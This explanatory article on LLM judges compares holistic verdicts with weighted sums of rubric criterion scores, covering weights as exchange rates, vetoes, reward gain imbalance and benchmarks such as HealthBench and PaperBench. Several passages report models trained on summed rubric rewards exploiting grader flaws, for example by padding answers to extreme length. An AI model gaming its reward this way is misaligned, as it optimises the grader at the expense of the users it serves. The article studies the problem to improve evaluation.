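# Holistic judgement versus weighted sums of criterion scores in LLM grading

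## How LLM judges turn criteria into a grade

Language models write medical advice, research summaries and travel plans that have no answer key, and they write far more than people can mark. Developers therefore use another language model, called an LLM judge, for much of the marking. The judge can either score a text on several criteria, with a formula adding up the scores, or give the text one overall verdict. The two methods sometimes produce different winners.

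*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with two answers about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the criteria are the correct fact, the heading and the closing, all weighted equally, the wrong answer scores two out of three and the correct answer scores one, although almost anyone would judge the correct answer better.

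In that case the error is clearly in the total. Most cases are less clear, because overall verdicts can also be unreliable. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) cites earlier findings that these verdicts change with prompt format and reasoning style, particularly in mathematics and coding.

Developers use the grades to rank models and, increasingly, to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each a number (the reward), and an update makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Over hundreds of updates, the model drifts towards whatever raises the reward, including anything the grading method scores too highly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on summed scores on medical criteria. The model answered the prompt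 "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters, and a judge failed the answer on both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

### Rubrics and the weighted sum

A rubric lists criteria for grading a text, often with a weight on each. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes binary criteria, which a text either meets or does not, from ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels, and nominal criteria, which have unordered categories. The judge's verdict on a criterion is the criterion score, and the weight sets how much that score counts toward the grade.

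The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes grades comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or in weights.

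One rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but a prudent doctor starts with about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is risky. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues set each criterion's weight by hand according to its label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall", or common mistake.

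In an invented example, Answer A sets out the full calculation, then recommends a reduced dose without explaining the reduction. The reduced dose is still far above 150 mEq. Answer B just recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of overcorrection.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | 0 | 1 |
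| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 (important) | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation before the adjusted dose | 0.7 (important) | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (important) | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 (optional) | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 (pitfall) | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum, out of 5.3** | | **2.7** | **2.6** |

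Answer A wins, 0.51 to 0.49. A clinician who trusted the reference answer would presumably prefer B, which gets the dose right.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes equal weights as the typical choice in existing rubric-based judges. Some judges also allow negative weights for things an answer should not do. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract these penalties, divide by the sum of the positive weights only, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

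### Three ways to reach a grade

Gunjal and colleagues call the procedure in the table explicit aggregation. The judge scores each criterion by itself, and the formula combines the scores into a grade. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call to the judge for every criterion to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria.

Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one score. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by giving the judge the criteria with their labels and having it rate from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfied them. They told it to consider the criteria "holistically" but gave it no formula, so the judge had to decide how much to lower the rating when an answer missed an essential criterion. They call this method implicit aggregation, and it gave the best results overall in their training runs.

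The judge can also grade without a rubric. Given the prompt, it either rates one answer from 1 to 10 or picks the better of two answers.

Whole-list scoring uses criteria fixed in advance, as a sum does, but the judge combines them internally, as it does when forming an overall preference. As a result, the word "holistic" has two meanings. Rao and Callison-Burch, who draw on educational measurement, use it for a rubric that yields a single score over several criteria. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* uses it for a judge that produces an overall score or preference by intuition.

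This difference affects how to interpret experiments. If whole-list scoring beats the sum on the same rubric, the likely cause is how the criteria are combined, though scoring them one at a time may also change the individual verdicts. If a rubric-free preference beats the sum, both the criteria and the way of combining them have changed, and the rubric may have been a poor list.

A judge described as "rubric-free" may still be given criteria in its prompt, so the label needs checking against the prompt. The blind judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* saw no rubric, but its instructions effectively gave it a short generic one by telling it to weigh, in order, whether an answer responds to the question, fits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length.

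Some tools report both a holistic judgement and weighted scores. One is the Amazon Web Services (AWS) judge built on its Nova 2.0 Lite model and documented on AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* page. For each prompt, the model generates criteria and weights, scores two answers on them, and then outputs a preference for one answer or a tie. The user also gets each answer's weighted score and the margin between the two. The preferred answer can have the lower weighted score. AWS keeps the preference in such cases to preserve "holistic reasoning", and it treats the weighted scores as a diagnostic aid.

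### Where the weights decide the winner

For many pairs of answers, the choice of weights cannot change the ranking because one answer Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Allowing ties matters in practice because two answers often get the same score on a criterion. In training logs of a small model rewarded for correctness and length, *GPDPO* (2026) counted 52,421 dominance relations among the pairs it examined, compared with 6,374 when one answer had to be strictly better on both criteria.

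Any sum with positive weights agrees with dominance. Write $d_k$ for A's score on criterion $k$ minus B's. The gap between the two totals, before normalisation, is

$$\sum_k w_k d_k .$$

If A dominates B, no $d_k$ is negative and at least one is positive, so the gap is positive as long as every weight is above zero. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a weight of zero on the one criterion where A is better would erase its lead.

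In a conflict pair, each answer beats the other on at least one criterion, so the winner depends on the weights. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I get to campus?" The first answer offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second picks a single option and uses at most 12 words. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first answer's two strengths and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes it lose by the same margin. If a rubric permits both weightings, it doesn't determine a winner for this pair, and a judge that picks one is relying on an assumption that isn't in the rubric.

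The bicarbonate answers are a conflict pair too. Cutting the weight of optional criteria from 0.3 to 0.1 puts B ahead, 2.6 to 2.5. Raising the weight of essential criteria does not change which answer scores higher, because each answer meets exactly one of the two.

The choice of positive weights affects how two answers rank only when each answer is better on some criterion. When one answer dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. In one large set of human ratings, dominance settles about 78 percent of comparisons. Weights can still matter in training when the order is settled, because the size of the gap between two rewards can affect the update. If an overall preference goes to the dominated answer, no positive weights can reproduce it, so something other than the weights must explain it.

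### Wrong weights, wrong rule or wrong criteria

A sum and an overall verdict can part for three reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) points out that a rubric whose criteria are all sound can still misrepresent quality if it puts the weight on the wrong ones. This can happen unintentionally. In another constructed case from Yang and colleagues, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Each criterion has the same assigned weight, but the recommendation earns credit three times.

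The combination rule itself may be wrong, in which case no set of weights would fix it. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength on one criterion makes up for failure on another. Rubric writers often intend something stricter. The instructions to rubric writers in *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, reserve the top weight of +3 for a criterion without which the response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete". The prompt Gunjal and colleagues used to generate their medical rubrics describes a response that lacks an essential item as invalid. In a weighted sum, the same failure only lowers the score, and points from other criteria can offset it. A veto, which fails the whole answer if it misses a key criterion, would match the wording better. But applied literally to the bicarbonate rubric, a veto would fail both answers, since each lacks one essential item. Pan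 and colleagues note that their own additive model cannot express vetoes, strict priorities or interactions (cases where the value of meeting one criterion depends on another), and that these need separate rules.

The criteria themselves may also be at fault, because the list may omit something that matters or include criteria that reward the worse answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested the effect of different lists on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6 percent of the time with no rubric and 42.9 percent of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone. With a carefully refined list and equal weights, its accuracy rose to 70.0 percent, and a weighting that discounts correlated criteria raised it to 73.3 percent. In this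 test, improving the list raised accuracy far more than changing the weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that, with criteria and criterion scores held fixed, neither that weighting scheme nor a hierarchical sum consistently improved accuracy.

A complete list of criteria can still produce a wrong grade if the judge misapplies it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human experts on individual rubric items. Where the experts saw a violation, the judges agreed 89 to 98 percent of the time. But the judges were stricter than the experts about what counts as satisfying an item, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently.

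Researchers do not always agree on which of these causes is responsible. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that training on rubric rewards can produce answers that the training judge scores highly but a stronger judge does not. They attributed this to failures of the training judge and limitations of the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal and attributes much of it to summing the criterion scores.

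The causes can also be hard to tell apart within a single result, as another example from the same paper shows. Its researchers had one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade a model's answers to science questions from before and after training on summed rubric scores. When the judge compared whole answers, it preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. When it scored the same answers on four equally weighted criteria, it put the trained model 12 to 13 points lower out of 100, mainly because far more of its answers failed the criterion against padding and repetition. That criterion may weigh too much at a quarter of the total, or the list may lack a criterion for completeness, which the trained model's answers had more of and which none of the four criteria rewards directly. The total may also not be the grade that needs correcting, since a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, compared whole answers too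 and preferred the *untrained* model in about 90 percent of pairs.

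## What a weighted sum assumes and what its weights do

Some preferences cannot be written as a weighted sum. Suppose the two criteria for grading an answer to a patient are whether it names the right drug and whether it states an exact dose. An exact dose improves the answer if the drug is right but makes it worse if the drug is wrong, because the patient may act on it. A weighted sum adds the same number of points for the dose in both cases. That number would have to be positive when the drug is right and negative when it is wrong, so no choice of weights works.

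The property missing here is preferential independence. A group of criteria is preferentially independent if, when two answers have the same scores on all the other criteria, the comparison between them doesn't depend on what those shared scores are. When this holds for every group, the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. Every weighted sum has this property, because the terms that two answers share cancel out of the difference between their totals.

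The economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse in 1960. If at least three criteria matter, their scales are continuous and the preference has no sudden jumps, then mutual preferential independence guarantees that some additive score reproduces the preference. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the condition a standard check in decision analysis with their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The additive score has the form

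$$V=\sum_k v_k(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the answer's level on criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is a curve that converts the level into value. A weighted sum of raw scores also assumes that every curve is a straight line, so that moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is worth as much as moving from 4 to 5.

Checking the criteria one at a time can miss preferences that no weighted sum can represent. A reader might always count both explanation and brevity as merits, yet prefer a long, explained answer to a short, unexplained one when both are correct, and the short one when both are wrong, because it wastes less of her time. A sum would need explanation to outweigh brevity in the first case and brevity to outweigh explanation in the second, which is impossible if the weights and the scores on those two criteria stay the same.

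Many rubrics use pass/fail criteria, for which the straight-line assumption is harmless because there are only two levels. However, Debreu's theorem doesn't cover these criteria, and independence alone may not be enough for a weighted sum to work. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that an order over combinations of five yes/no items can satisfy independence even though no set of weights reproduces that order.

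### Weights as exchange rates

Where a weighted sum fits, the weights are exchange rates between criteria. If one criterion has a weight of 4 and two others have weights of 2 each, meeting the first makes up for failing the other two. Only the ratios between weights affect rankings, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves the rankings unchanged.

The ratio between two weights can be interpreted only if the scales of their criteria are known. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, notes that longer responses tend to meet more criteria, and it reports length-adjusted scores as well as plain ones. Suppose a grader adjusts for length by deducting 0.0001 points per character, and scores accuracy 0 or 1 with a weight of 0.5. An extra 5,000 characters would then lower the score as much as an inaccurate answer, even though the weight on length is far smaller.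 If the grader measured length in thousands of characters, the same deduction would require a weight of 0.1.

A criterion's influence on the sum also depends on how widely its scores vary. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe criteria that measure how closely a text matches a target. An answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion barely affects which ranks higher. Before summing, they stretch the scores within each group of answers to the same prompt. If the group has scores on both sides of a pass threshold, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If every answer passes, the scores are spread over the upper half of the scale, and if every answer fails, over the lower half.

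In a group where every answer passes and the scores run from 0.91 to 0.99, this widens the gap between best and worst from 0.08 to 0.5, although the written weight stays the same. It also makes the exchange rate depend on which answers are in the group, so a difference of 0.08 counts for much less if another answer scores 0.6.

The sodium bicarbonate rubric shows what an exchange rate can imply. Gunjal and colleagues published it with whole-number weights as well as labels, and the six positive weights total 22. The two answers compared here are invented, and the comparison assumes that the reference answer of about 150 mEq is correct. One answer recommends the full 780 mEq and warns about overcorrection. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why the first correction should be partial, but shows no calculation.

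| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps before the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** | **9** |

The rubric also deducts a point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection, but both answers mention it. The full-dose answer scores higher, 10/22 to 9/22, even though it recommends more than five times the reference dose.

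Under these weights, applying the formula and arriving at the recommended dose each earn 5 points, so those two items cancel. The answer with the dangerous dose wins because it earns another 5 points for interpreting the base deficit and using the patient's data, while the partial-dose answer earns another 4 for explaining the partial correction. If $w$ is the weight on the dose and the other weights stay fixed, the partial-dose answer wins only when $w+4>10$, or $w>6$. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics cap weights at 5, so a rubric writer who followed them could not correct the order by raising that weight alone. Lowering the formula's weight from 5 to 3 would correct it, but the instructions give every essential item a 5.

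A clinician might also object that the formula deserves credit only if the answer then reduces the result to a safe dose. The two criteria would then interact, and changing the weights could correct this pair without capturing that rule.

### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is the weight written in the rubric. Its effective weight is its influence on the final ranking, which also depends on the answers. If every answer meets a criterion, or every answer fails it, the criterion adds the same amount to every total and does not affect the ranking.

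One way to measure effective weight is to divide up the variance of the total score $T$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(c_k,T)$$

Each term is one criterion's contribution to the differences between answers. For a pass/fail criterion uncorrelated with the others, the contribution is $w^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass. A 5-point criterion that 98 percent of answers pass contributes 0.49, while a 2-point criterion that half of them pass contributes 1.0, about twice as much.

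This is an average over a particular set of answers, and the 2 percent that fail the heavier criterion still lose 5 points. The average also changes as models improve. A safety criterion that separates weak models may have almost no influence among strong ones that all pass it.

Correlated criteria raise each other's effective weight, because an answer that meets one tends to meet the others. In the bicarbonate rubric, suppose an answer shows 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 and then recommends a smaller dose. It meets the criteria for the formula and the steps, and it uses one piece of the patient data that a third criterion requires. Those three criteria carry 11 of the 22 points, so half of the rubric largely measures whether the answer shows its arithmetic. The right dose and its explanation carry 9 points.

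Shen and colleagues tested one response to this problem, a weighting that discounts correlated criteria. But correlation does not prove double counting. Accuracy and clear writing may go together because stronger models are better at both, and a grader may have good reason to credit each in full.

### Unequal gains from equal weights

The judge's own scoring can also make effective weights differ from nominal ones. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that return continuous scores in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. The judge is asked whether an answer meets a criterion, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives "Yes" to the probability it gives "No". The score is therefore a large positive or negative number when the judge is confident and close to zero when it is unsure.

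Fan and colleagues define the reward gain of criterion $k$, written $\Delta_k$, as the average score of answers that truly meet the criterion minus the average score of those that do not. Meeting the criterion adds $w_k\Delta_k$ to the weighted sum on average, rather than the $w_k$ the rubric writer intended. Criteria with equal weights but different gains therefore have unequal influence, which they call reward gain imbalance.

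Mistral-7B, a small judge, had gains with a mean of 22.0 and a variance of 86.2 on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. At equal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below it. Part of that spread may be noise, since the averages come from separate groups of candidate answers.

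Converting the scores to pass or fail did not remove the imbalance. With pass-or-fail scores, the gain equals the share of satisfying answers that the judge passes minus the share of unsatisfying answers it passes. A perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. Mistral-7B averaged 0.71, and its gain again varied between criteria.

To see when this changes a ranking, Fan and colleagues split the difference between the rewards of two answers $i$ and $j$ into three parts:

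$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between the score and the judge's average for answers with the same true label. The first term is what the difference would be if all gains were equal and the judge's scores had no noise. The second term comes from the unequal gains, and the third from the noise.

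In an invented case with no noise, three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 8. Answer $i$ meets the second and third criteria, and answer $j$ meets only the first. The first term puts $i$ ahead by 5.3, but the second puts $j$ ahead by 9.3, so $j$ wins by 4 despite meeting fewer criteria.

Unequal gains can also help if the better answer happens to meet the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's raw scores ranked the better answer higher in 99.00 percent of pairs where the imbalance favoured it and in 86.44 percent of pairs where the imbalance favoured the worse answer.

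When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that all gains were equal, the results mostly got worse, even though the rescaling used the correct labels, which a grader would not normally have. The share of candidate groups ranked entirely in the right order fell from 75.30 percent with raw scores to 70.26 percent with rescaled scores on PointRubric, and from 14.87 to 12.39 percent on RubricHub-6, a second dataset whose labels come from a model. Rescaling divides each score by its criterion's gain, so it magnifies noise where the gain is small because the judge is unsure.

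Clipping extreme scores worked better. For each group of answers, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that interval to the nearest end. Before weighting, each criterion can then contribute no more than the width of the interval to the gap between two answers. With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.22 percent on PointRubric and 16.11 percent on RubricHub-6. The gains were modest, and the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B reached 84.89 and 36.99 percent without clipping.

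Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the official importance weights in PointRubric. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups in four, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. They conclude that importance is an unreliable guide to weights, but their test puts importance weights at a disadvantage because it defines the correct order by the number of criteria an answer meets, counting each criterion once. The study shows how well a judge's scores recover that count, but not whether the count matches anyone's preference between the answers.

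### How published rubrics set their weights

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, excluding zero. The judge marks every criterion as met or unmet, and meeting a negative one means that the answer contains the fault it describes. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes, averaging then gives every conversation equal weight, however many criteria it has. The score for one conversation is

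$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the criterion is met. Since only positive points enter the denominator, a perfect answer scores 1 and a bad one can score below 0. The same 10 points are worth 0.4 in a rubric with 25 positive points and 0.1 in one with 100.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) evaluate their company's medical assistant in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* and give an example of weighted scoring. A user asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding after treatment. The paper lists four criteria: 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor, and a 10-point deduction for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but did not tell the user to call for help or specify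 the dose, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

This rubric counts calling for help twice, awarding 10 points for it and deducting 10 if it is missing, which changes how answers rank. An answer that gives both treatments but never mentions getting help scores 7 + 8 − 10 = 5, while one that says only to call for help at once scores 10. Without the deduction, the first answer would win by 15 to 10. In an emergency, the double count arguably produces the better ranking, although a single criterion worth 20 points would make the priority easier to see.

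Descriptions of HealthBench scoring differ on how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score to between 0 and 1, which would turn the assistant's −0.12 into 0. *KMed-31B Technical Report* instead averages the unclipped scores and clips only the mean. For two conversations that score 0.6 and −0.4, the first method gives an average of 0.3 and the second gives 0.1. Under the first method, further harmful statements don't lower an answer's score once it reaches 0.

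The case for these weights rests on the physicians' expertise. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, uses a similar scheme of up to 10 points in either direction and tells rubric designers to allocate points by "clinical and informational importance". That helps designers rank items, but gives them much less guidance on whether one item should be worth twice or five times as much as another.

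Gunjal and colleagues likewise argue that weights should put factual correctness ahead of style. They chose category labels over finer numerical weights because labels are easier to implement and interpret. This changed the relative weights of some items considerably. In the published bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall is worth a fifth as much as an essential item (1 point against 5), but under the label weights it is worth nine tenths as much. They acknowledge that such weights can be hard to tune. In one of their training comparisons, rubrics without the labels led to a HealthBench score of 38.8 percent and rubrics with them led to 37.2 percent. They regard this difference as minimal.

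*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead arranges its criteria in a tree. The benchmark tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers, and its rubrics split each replication into smaller and smaller tasks. The judge marks each of the 8,316 tasks at the ends of the branches as pass or fail. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, up to the root. People set every weight by hand, relative only to the other children of the same parent.

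A task's share of the final grade is therefore the product of its shares at each level. If a rubric has two main branches of equal weight, one with 2 equally weighted tasks and the other with 20, each task in the first branch counts for 25 percent of the grade and each task in the second for 2.5 percent. Splitting a branch into more tasks doesn't change its total weight, whereas in a flat list with equal weights the branch's weight would grow. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 end tasks, of which 1,815 check whether code ran and 22 check whether the results match the paper. In a flat list with equal weights, those 22 tasks would make up about 1 percent of the grade.

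Starace and colleagues say that the weights reflect a task's importance to the paper and not necessarily its difficulty, so that agents gain most from replicating the important parts. For each paper, one of its original authors helped to write the rubric and checked it. Starace and colleagues still describe other possible rubrics for the same papers as "no less valid". They also note that later tasks depend on earlier ones, but that the rubric does not specify which ones are necessary. The score is therefore one reasonable measure of replication among several, and because it is a weighted sum, it does not account for those dependencies.

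### Whether the weights track importance

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* tested the weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional and computer tasks. For each task, GPT-5.5 played a panel of five specialists and voted on which criteria were essential. The researchers compared the ranking by votes with the ranking by weight. In 12 rubrics, the panel gave every criterion the same level of support, so there was no ranking to compare. Across the other 48, the average rank correlation was only 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 of them, meaning the panel tended to consider the heavier criteria less essential.

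A weak correlation does not show that the experts chose badly, because a simulated panel can be wrong and five votes per criterion distinguish importance only coarsely. The same study found that an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would still keep 95 percent of its score on average. This is almost unavoidable in long rubrics, because each of 20 equally weighted criteria is worth 5 percent of the score.

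Other researchers have defended their weights by showing that different ones give similar results. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a study of how people explain events in their lives, combined four measures with equal weights and then tried 200 random weightings. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.964 and never fell below 0.931. Even at 0.964, about one pair in twelve changes order if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The correlation also includes pairs in which one output dominates the other, whose order doesn't depend on the weights, so a high value is weak evidence that the order of the conflict pairs is stable.

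*PSYCHE* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots that conduct psychiatric assessments, weights findings about impulsivity at 5, behaviour at 2 and the patient's subjective account at 1. Its scores still agreed closely with expert scores when the researchers varied the weights, and they concluded that the arbitrary choice of weights had little effect on validity. However, the expert score is itself a weighted combination of the same elements, so the agreement shows only that the automatic and expert scores on those elements lead to similar totals. An expert asked for one overall verdict might combine the elements differently.

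## Veto criteria and interactions in theory

In a weighted sum, credit on some criteria can offset a failure on another under most weightings. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, give an example where this seems wrong. A model is asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 FIFA World Cup. It writes that Qatar was the host, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The last step follows from the one before it and the text reads fluently, so a judge that gives one number for quality may rate it highly. Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring logic and facts separately doesn't help if a formula then merges the scores into one number.

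Decision analysts call a rule non-compensatory if strength elsewhere cannot make up for certain failures.

### Rules that limit compensation

Let $x_k$ be an answer's score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1. A conjunctive rule sets a threshold $t_k$ for each criterion and passes an answer only if

$$x_k \ge t_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A grader can also apply this rule to part of a rubric. For instance, the conjunctive grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines several criteria into one item that an answer earns only by meeting them all.

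The minimum rule grades an answer by its lowest score, $\min_k x_k$. It compares scores for different criteria directly, so a 0.6 for accuracy has to be as good as a 0.6 for clarity. Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, therefore defines the rule on values, using a separate function for each criterion to convert its levels into values.

A lexicographic order puts the criteria in order of priority. Answer A beats answer B if

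$$x^A_j > x^B_j \quad \text{at the first criterion } j \text{ on which they differ,}$$

so lower priorities only break ties. Zhang and colleagues use a two-level version for questions with retrieved documents. An answer that appears word for word in the documents counts as certified, and the judge's own preference can never lift an uncertified answer above a certified one.

A veto with a cap leaves the weighted sum $S$ alone unless the answer fails the veto criterion $v$:

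$$G=\begin{cases} S & \text{if } x_v\ge t_v\\ \min(S,c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A cap of $c=0$ fails the answer outright.

The geometric mean falls between these rules and the sum. With weights that add up to 1, it is

$$\prod_k x_k^{w_k}.$$

When scores are multiplied with equal weights, doubling one makes up for halving another. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 on clarity compensates for a fall on accuracy from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The lower a score is, the larger the percentage drop in the grade when that score loses a tenth of a point, and a score of zero makes the whole grade zero.

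The table applies the rules to three invented answers. Accuracy comes first in the lexicographic order, all thresholds are 0.5, and the veto caps inaccurate answers at 0.4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Equal-weight sum** | 0.63 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.43 | **0.62** | 0.60 |
| **Minimum** | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.6** |
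| **Conjunctive rule** | fail | fail | **pass** |
| **Lexicographic rank** | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| **Veto with cap** | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.60** |

The sum puts C last. The geometric mean moves it ahead of A but not B, and the other four rules put it first.

On pass/fail criteria, the geometric mean is no longer a compromise, because a single failure makes it zero, just as it does the minimum. Some graders might avoid this by giving failed criteria a small positive score such as 0.01. The geometric mean is then 0.01 raised to the power of the failed criteria's share of the total weight, so it ranks answers exactly as a weighted sum does.

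A veto can fail because of a small detail in how scores are combined. In *OG-Rank* (2025), a method for training a ranking model, the judge scores five areas, including safety, from −3 to 3. A failed veto check sets that area to −3, but the final score is a weighted sum, so high scores in other areas can outweigh it. With equal weights, an output with a catastrophic safety failure and perfect scores elsewhere would average 1.8, compared with 0.6 for an output that earned 60 percent of the credit in every area.

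Zhang and colleagues tried a different formula for scoring single reasoning steps. If logic and factual support both score at least 0.5, the step gets a weighted sum of seven scores, in which those two have weights of 0.2 each. Otherwise it gets the lower of the two. This stops a fluent falsehood from scoring well, but it can also give a worse step a higher score. A step with 0.5 on both and 0 on the other five gets 0.2. If both fall to 0.49, the step gets 0.49. Capping the sum at the lower of the two scores, instead of replacing it with that score, would avoid this.

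### Imitating a veto with a large weight

On pass/fail criteria, a weighted sum can reproduce a veto if the weight is large enough. Let the veto criterion have weight $w_v$ and let the other weights, all positive, add up to $W$. The worst answer that meets the veto criterion scores $w_v$, and the best answer that fails it scores $W$. Every answer that meets it therefore ranks above every answer that fails it exactly when

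$$w_v > W.$$

The haemophilia rubric from HealthBench meets this condition because it effectively assigns 20 points to calling for help and 15 to treatment. For the published bicarbonate rubric to meet it, the dose would need to be worth more than 18 points instead of 5.

A weight this large leaves a smaller share of the score for the other criteria. With ten ordinary criteria worth 1 point each, the veto criterion needs more than 10 points, say 11, for a total of 21. Divided by that total, scores range from 0 to 0.48 for answers that fail the veto criterion and from 0.52 to 1 for answers that meet it. Each ordinary criterion is worth 4.8% of the total, compared with 9.1% if all eleven criteria had equal weights.

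Each additional veto leaves ordinary criteria a smaller share of the total. With three veto criteria of weight $v$, an answer that meets only the veto criteria scores $3v$, and an answer that fails one of them but meets everything else scores $2v+10$. For the first answer to score higher, each veto must be worth more than 10 points. At 11 points each, the total is 43, and an ordinary criterion is worth 2.3 points out of 100. A full lexicographic order over ten pass/fail criteria can use weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, but the last criterion is then worth less than a tenth of a point out of 100.

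The order of the answers within each group doesn't change, but any procedure that uses the size of the gaps between totals will mostly reflect the veto. If 90 percent of answers meet a veto criterion with weight 11, it contributes $11^2\times0.9\times0.1=10.9$ to the variance of the total. Ten uncorrelated ordinary criteria with weight 1, each met by half the answers, together contribute 2.5. The veto then accounts for 81 percent of the variance, although only one answer in ten fails it.

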